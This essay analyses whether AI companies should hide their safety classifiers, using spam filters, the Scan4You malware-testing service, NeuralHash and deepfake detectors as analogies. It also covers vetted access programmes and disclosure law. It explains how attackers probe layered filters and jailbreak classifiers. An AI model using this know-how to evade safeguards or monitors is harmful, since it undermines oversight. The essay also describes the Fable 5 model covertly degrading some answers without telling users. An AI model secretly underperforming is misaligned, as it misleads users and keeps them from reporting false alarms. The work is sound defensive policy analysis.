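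AI researchers have often borrowed the case for openness from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined this habit after OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. They argue that publishing software flaws usually helps defenders because a patch is easy to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users quickly. Flaws in other fields are harder to fix. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

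A jailbreak falls between the two. The company can install a repair centrally, as with a website, but the repair may be incomplete and may block honest users. Shevlane and Dafoe also observe that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a technique but not to discover it. Many of the forum members who were looking for new jailbreak prompts fit that description.

### Spam filters

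Spam filters are the closest earlier equivalent of AI safety classifiers, since both score text and block whatever passes a threshold. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much spammers gained from being able to test two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. In their scenario, the spammer padded each message with words typical of legitimate email. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

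| Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,100 and 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 and 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Keeping spammers from testing the filters would have hindered them but not stopped them, because public word lists alone were enough to get half the spam through.

Of the two filters, the maximum-entropy one did better on ordinary email, missing 31% less spam for the same number of false alarms. It was also slightly harder to beat for a spammer who couldn't test it. But a spammer who could send enough test messages needed only 9 words to beat it, compared with 29 for the other filter. A company that chose its filter by accuracy on ordinary email would therefore have picked the one that was easier to beat with enough testing. An AI company that tests its classifiers only with fixed prompts could make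 the same mistake.

Lowd and Meek also considered confusing the spammer with occasional wrong answers, which every honest user would get too. A patient spammer can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If a filter gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time, so the spammer needs about five times as many queries.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. The attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%. They retrained both filters on 5,000 extra messages, with the spam altered in the same way. In three of the four tests, the retrained filters blocked slightly more attacking spam than the originals had blocked of ordinary spam, and in the fourth they blocked 0.15% less. But the spammers in these tests kept using their old word lists. Lowd and Meek could only "assume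 (and hope!)" that a company would retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

Retraining should work less well against the most dangerous users of AI. A spammer has to send millions of messages to make money, so the words that help spam get past the filter soon show up in the training data. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through. Somebody who wants help with a weapon may need only one successful conversation, which gives the company very little to learn from.

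### Antivirus scanners and Scan4You

Criminals have already used antivirus software in almost exactly the way the argument about AI filters predicts. They practised on widely sold products and then attacked important organisations that used the same ones. From at least 2009 to 2016, a service called Scan4You let them check, for a fee, whether antivirus programs would detect their malware. It had at least thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. The antivirus programs it checked included some that protected large retailers, banks and government agencies.

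One Scan4You customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States, which cost one retailer about $292 million. Another used the service while developing Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers. The court put total losses at $20.5 billion. Some of these attacks would presumably have succeeded without Scan4You, since criminals could buy antivirus programs and test malware on their own machines, but the service made testing cheaper and easier.

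Legitimate scanning services share uploaded files with antivirus companies, so anyone who tests malware there also warns the defenders. Scan4You promised not to share files. It turned off the feature that reported scanned files to the security company Trend Micro, but it also checked whether web addresses had a bad reputation, and those checks went to Trend Micro's servers. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* reports that the company monitored these checks from 2012. Criminals usually checked their addresses just before a new campaign, so Trend Micro could often block an address before they used it.

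This is an example of Swire's hidden camera. Criminals learned a great deal from the file scans without the defenders learning anything. The address checks also gave criminals an answer, but they alerted the defenders. Testing a closed AI model is like the address checks, because every test passes through the company's servers, while testing a filter that people can download is like the file scans. However, Trend Micro is describing its own success and doesn't report how many of the attacks it stopped.

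Arrests also had an effect. Scan4You went offline in May 2017, and Trend Micro saw no significant rise in traffic at its one remaining large competitor, so most customers seem to have stopped using such public services. Some may have switched to private testing, which Trend Micro would not have seen. A service that pooled accounts to test jailbreaks would be similar to Scan4You, and the police could pursue it in the same way.

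### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. A program on the phone, NeuralHash, would turn each photo into a 96-bit fingerprint meant to stay the same if somebody resized or compressed the photo. The system would then compare this fingerprint with those of the known images.

Within two weeks a developer found NeuralHash in iPhone software already in use and published a working copy. Within hours, other people had produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022), Struppek and colleagues showed that small changes to a picture could also alter its fingerprint, which would let a known image escape detection.

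Apple replied that the published copy was not the final version. It had also kept other parts of the system inaccessible. The system hid match results from the phone, and once an account had about 30 matches, a second fingerprinting program on Apple's servers would check them before anyone reviewed the account. People with the published copy could therefore test whether changing a photo altered its fingerprint, but not whether the whole system would have caught them. The second program would have helped catch false matches but not missed ones, because a photo that escaped the first check would never have reached it.

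Apple postponed the plan that September, mainly because of privacy objections, and abandoned it in December 2022, so nobody knows how well the hidden parts would have withstood attack. The case is a good guide to filters that run on users' own devices, but less so to filters on a company's servers, which attackers can't take apart on their own machines.

### Deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector estimates whether AI made a picture, video or recording. A public detector helps a journalist check a suspicious video, but it also lets a forger test a fake before releasing it. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes this as a "detection dilemma", in which a detector becomes easier to evade as more people gain access to it.

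Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, measured how much access to a deepfake detector helps an attacker. The detector initially scored 0.95, meaning that it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real picture 95% of the time. Attackers who could examine the detector lowered its score to 0.0005, while attackers with no access to it lowered the score to 0.22. Secrecy made a large difference, but the secret detector still did worse than guessing, which would score 0.5.

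Developers can respond by retraining or by limiting who gets the detector. In 2020 Microsoft offered its Video Authenticator only through a partner organisation, to groups such as news outlets and political campaigns. Leibowicz and colleagues consulted people from universities, technology platforms, the media and civil society, and concluded that no single policy was best. The right choice depends on who needs the detector and how capable the likely forgers are.

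Withholding a detector deprives journalists of its help. An AI safety filter, by contrast, protects people who never see it, so a company can hide its details without removing that protection. The secrecy instead hurts honest users whose requests the filter blocks, because they may never find out why.

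## Tiered access and withheld defences

### Refusals that all look alike

The mildest way to withhold information is to make every refusal look the same, whatever caused it. In FAR.AI's STACK study with UK AISI, an attack succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could tell which layer had blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues, who ran the study, advise companies to send every kind of rejection in the same format and after the same delay.

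A filter that reveals which layer blocked a request could make an attack much easier, because the attacker can work on one layer at a time. Similarly, a lock with three dials of 100 positions has a million combinations, but a thief needs at most 300 tries if each dial clicks at the right position. The comparison is rough, since real layers overlap and are much less regular than dials. McKenzie and colleagues let their filters block up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial product could, and the attack still worked.

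Anthropic and OpenAI currently give developers some information about why a request was blocked. When a classifier blocks a developer's request to Fable 5, Anthropic returns a reason with a category. OpenAI tells its security customers that a block by the surrounding system looks different from a refusal by the model, and one of its error codes names the cyber policy. Developers whose products have stopped working need some of this information to decide whether to change the request, switch models or apply for special access. A company could give much of that help privately. OpenAI already asks customers to quote a request's ID when they complain, so its staff could look up the cause without putting it in every reply. Honest developers would wait longer for an explanation, but an attacker sending a thousand probes would find it hard to get an explanation for each one through customer support.

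Hiding some clues would make users wait longer for answers. When an output classifier cuts off an answer partway, the user can tell that the input classifier let the request through. To hide this, the company would have to hold back every answer until the output classifier had read all of it. If an answer took 40 seconds to write, the user would see nothing for 40 seconds.

FAR.AI's other recommendation is to keep the models used as filters strictly separate from anything the public can download. Otherwise an attacker can practise privately on the filter or a similar model. Separation didn't fully stop the STACK attack, which still worked 33% of the time on a system it hadn't been developed on, and attackers can still copy a filter's decisions by probing it. Separation also means that small developers can't use the best filters in their own products, and that independent researchers can't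 examine the filters' inner workings for faults.

### The hidden limit on Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it hid from users that it was intervening in some requests about building advanced AI models. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original wording of the system card, Anthropic's safety document for the model. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, less well than it could, and the user would see no notice, whereas it passed requests about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model.

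According to *Behold Mythos!*, the targets included the design of AI chips and the systems used to train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic's terms already banned people from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would also hold back those most willing to break the terms.

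Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the case of those who think AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Some of the critics were safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. The company reversed the policy within 48 hours, as Maxwell Zeff of Wired first reported, and rewrote the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model, and the switch is visible.

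Anthropic has explained more clearly than any other company what a developer gains by hiding a filter. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests, which let Anthropic ship the model quickly with very few false alarms. The company still apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned Goldman that users might see more false alarms as it refined the visible classifiers, so the hidden safeguard may indeed have produced fewer.

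When a company secretly gives poor answers instead of refusing, it harms the people its filter flags by mistake. A researcher who could have switched to another model the same afternoon after a refusal may instead build on a poor answer for weeks. The company also loses its best source of corrections, because users can't report false alarms they don't know about.

A hidden limit can also reduce other users' trust in the model. Suppose a model answers 2% of ordinary requests poorly without any interference, and a hidden limit weakens its answers to another 0.03%. The limit would then cause about one in every 68 poor answers. Nobody outside the company could tell which ones, so users would have some reason to suspect all of them.

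This limit protected Anthropic's view of how fast AI should advance, and its commercial position. If the filter restricted help with weapons, the argument for secrecy would be stronger, but so would the argument against misleading people, because a silently weakened answer could cause harm when a toxicologist is treating a poisoned patient. Anthropic made its biology and cybersecurity filters visible from the start. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals.

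### Review after the fact

A company can keep a filter's verdict secret without changing the answer. It can let the reply through, flag the conversation, and later review everything the account has done. If the pattern looks bad enough, it closes the account. The company can disclose this practice in its terms without revealing which requests it flagged.

Such a review gives an attacker far less information than instant blocks do. Two hundred yes/no verdicts carry up to 200 bits. A ban after 200 requests is a single yes/no result, so it carries at most one bit, plus whatever the attacker can infer from its timing. The attacker also needs a new account before testing a guess about what triggered the ban.

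Nor does a reviewer need to be very good at spotting any one request. Suppose a dangerous project takes 100 requests and the review has only a 5% chance of noticing each. The chance that it notices at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If the attacker spreads the requests over ten accounts, the review still has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one account. But each account has only a 40% chance of being caught, so on average the attacker loses four and keeps six. For a ban to have much effect, the company has to link the accounts, for example through payment details.

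By the same sum, if one answer is enough to cause severe harm, later review has only a 5% chance of noticing it, and by then the attacker has the answer. How often one answer is enough depends on the subject. Anthropic says it wants the remaining jailbreaks to be slow and costly enough that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale. That suits cybercrime, where criminals make money by repeating their attacks. For biological weapons, the company's tests mostly examine long projects with many steps. A beginner would probably need help with a lot of those steps, but a team of experts stuck on one step might need help only once. Later review therefore works best behind a classifier that blocks the worst requests immediately, even though those blocks reveal more to attackers.

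Review is also expensive. If people had to read the most suspicious 0.1% of ten million requests a day, at five minutes each, a company would need about 100 full-time reviewers. Reviewers also need stored traffic to read. Anthropic keeps traffic from Mythos-class models for 30 days, which is long enough to find an attack in progress but not to trace a jailbreak that somebody found in January and saved until June. Anthropic logs every time an employee looks at the data and has promised not to train models on it.

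### Vetted access

A ban also fails if the banned person can come back under another name, which an anonymous service can't easily prevent. Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer a less filtered service to security professionals who prove their identity.

Project Glasswing is the most selective of these arrangements, and Anthropic periodically adds partners in consultation with the US government. Anthropic launched the Cyber Verification Program for everyone else in April 2026, alongside Claude Opus 4.7, for work such as penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission (reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*). The program had a single level until October.

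OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company then added levels for people willing to prove more about themselves, along with a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. The programme is now called Daybreak. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak.

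| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, including on Mythos models | Identity or business check, multi-factor login |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Proof of past security work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
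| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | All the security controls for Red Team Access and more, with a review involving the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on several models, but not on GPT-6 Astra | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
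| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra as well, plus specialised cyber models | Separate approval with stronger verification |

The companies differ most in what they give an individual. In April, Anthropic let only selected partners use a Mythos model. Since October, a freelance bug hunter with a paid subscription and a passport can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. OpenAI asks individuals for stronger proof at login but keeps its standard filters on Astra for everyone at the Blue level. Anthropic seems to rely more on the filters that remain at each level, while OpenAI seems to rely more on keeping its strongest model out of its lower level.

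Honest applicants can still meet limits and delays in both programmes. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's support forum, a user who wanted to join through Cursor learnt that only enterprise teams could. Anthropic says that Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two weeks it aims for, and that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Withholding the reasons helps stop people from learning how to pass the check, but it also means that honest applicants who fail don't know what to correct.

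### When the account is the weak point

A vetted user needs no jailbreak for the work the programme allows, and neither does anyone who steals or buys that user's account. The defence at this level therefore depends much more on knowing who is using the account than on filters. Members of criminal forums already trade ordinary chatbot accounts, and a vetted one should be worth more.

Limits on the number of users help to contain the risk of account theft. If each user has a 0.5% chance of having their account stolen in a given year, an organisation with 25 users has a 12% chance of at least one theft that year. With 75 users the chance is 31%, and with 1,000 it is over 99%. Defense Access has no default limit on users, though it unlocks less.

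Both companies have been tightening their login rules. Anthropic requires members to replace their API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment works for three or four days on average. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even at the lowest level. OpenAI's individual members have needed a physical security key since 1 October, and a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. These measures make it much harder to take over an account remotely, but they don't stop a member who sells access or who joined in order to misuse it. Both companies forbid sharing access outside the approved organisation, but they can enforce that rule only if they notice when someone breaks it.

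Some of the checks also depend on the applicant's word. Anthropic's system can refuse access to a group of users whose keys last too long, but for background checks and control of devices, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that the measures are in place. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised. It hasn't said how many accounts were affected or what the fault was, but removing access suggests that some people had got in without a proper check.

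Dividing access by subject limits the damage from a stolen account. Anthropic planned to give members of its programme for biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on. A thief who wanted help with hacking would gain nothing from a biologist's account. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that after August the programme mattered mainly to specialists in fields such as virology and toxicology, which the loosened public filter still blocked.

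Vetting may do as much good on the public service as in the vetted programme. Suppose 1,000 public users repeatedly trigger the cyber filter, of whom 950 are professionals doing their jobs and 50 are attackers. If 80% of the professionals move to the vetted programme, 190 remain, and the attackers' share rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers then waste much less time on innocent people, and the company can keep a wide safety margin on the public model without shutting experts out. Fewer honest users are also left rephrasing blocked requests and perhaps telling others what worked.

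### A classifier held in reserve

Vetting changes who encounters a filter. A company could also keep a filter from the public entirely by training a second classifier and leaving it switched off until the first one fails or a much more dangerous model is ready. A company with such a classifier would have good reason not to disclose it, so outsiders can't tell how common this is.

A withheld defence is attractive because nobody could have practised on it. An attacker who had saved ten jailbreaks that beat the public classifier would not know how many would also beat the withheld one. Because every attack on it would be a first attack, this is the situation where secrecy works best in Swire's model.

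The objection is that a classifier nobody has attacked may have obvious holes. Anthropic hid its limit on Fable 5 partly to save the time needed to make it robust. A team that expects no probing has less reason to prepare for it, and the company will discover the weakness when it can do the most harm.

Private testing answers part of the objection. A company can pay specialists to attack the reserve and can run it silently on real traffic to count its false alarms, as Anthropic did with its second-generation classifiers. But private testing can't reproduce the variety of attacks that come from a large public. For example, outside experts found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's regular testers had missed in one of those systems. The reserve also has to be built differently from the public classifier, because if the company trains both from the same model on the same examples, a jailbreak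 that beats one will probably beat the other.

Suppose a good reserve classifier would block each saved jailbreak with an independent probability of 80%. An attacker with ten would still have an 89% chance of getting at least one through, so the reserve would be a weak barrier against a patient attacker with a stock of techniques. But the attacker's first attempt would fail four times out of five, and the company would learn from the failure that a jailbreak it had never seen was in circulation. The reserve might therefore be more useful as an alarm. It could run all the time, block nothing and alert the company whenever it disagreed with the public classifier. The attacker would learn nothing about it from the replies. Like all later review, however, this wouldn't stop the answer that triggered the alert.

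Once the company uses a withheld defence to block attacks, people can start learning about it. UK AISI's testers got past Fable 5's filters for single exchanges within hours, so surprise may not help for long against skilled attackers. The company would then need another withheld defence, and each one takes testing time that could have gone into the filter everyone uses.

### Taking the knowledge out of the model

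All these defences work only if the attacker has to go through the company. Someone who stole a model's weights would face no classifiers, reviewers or identity checks. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated state group that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, but it didn't think such groups were making this a priority.

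A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that such a thief would gain less. Suppose a company removes material on cyberattacks, and its new model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%.

The model's failure rate has doubled, from 10% to 20%. But if the company's previous model scored 30%, the new one would have gained 60 points without the removal, and the removal has reduced that gain by only a sixth. A company that sells a programming assistant may find it hard to remove much more, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as writing and repairing programs. When Anthropic experimented with making Opus 4.7 worse at cyber tasks, it still put classifiers on the model.

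A model can also acquire an ability that nobody taught it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. The company's models did better than specialised protein models without being trained for the task. If general reasoning is enough to produce this ability, deleting the obvious documents from the training data won't reliably prevent it. Removal probably works better for rare, specific knowledge, such as an unusual laboratory procedure, than for a broad skill like programming.

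Removing material from a model's training data also withholds it from legitimate users. A company can exempt a vetted virologist from a classifier, but it can't give her knowledge that the model never learnt unless it trains a second model and restricts access to that one. Removal is one of the few defences left for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without a filter. Somebody with enough skill and computing power can still train the missing material back in, although that takes more work than typing a jailbreak.

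A great advantage of removal is that attackers can't get what has been removed by bypassing the filter, however much they have learnt about it through practice.

### What companies may leave out

Companies that withhold parts of their defences have to decide what to tell the public and governments. Two sets of rules address this directly, and both allow some secrecy.

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove anything that would make their safeguards less effective or expose sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, receives the fuller versions.

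California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike the European code, the law doesn't require developers to routinely send that text to a regulator.

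Both sets of rules would let a company hide how a classifier works while disclosing that it exists. That seems right in most cases. An attacker gains little from knowing that a company screens for biological weapons, but would benefit a good deal from knowing which kinds of request the classifier tends to miss. Publishing how many hours testers spent and how many serious jailbreaks they found would also help attackers little, and it would let outsiders judge whether the classifier works.

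Those figures are more credible when the testers are independent of the company. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, so they can see what the safeguards prevent. In September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again one model with two levels of safeguards, but UK AISI didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Such gaps in testing are more serious when a defence is withheld, because hobbyists and academics can't find the faults that official testers missed.

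More testers also mean more people who know the secret. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five testers and about 39% with 50. That is a reason to show the most sensitive details to only a few inspectors and let a larger group attack the system without seeing those details.

The hidden limit on Fable 5 is the best evidence that disclosure changes what companies do. Critics learnt of it from a paragraph in a 319-page document that Anthropic had published, and the company dropped the policy two days later. Under either the European or the Californian rules, a company could have argued for withholding that paragraph because it would help people evade the safeguard. European officials with the full report could still have objected, but the public in California might have seen only a note that something was missing.
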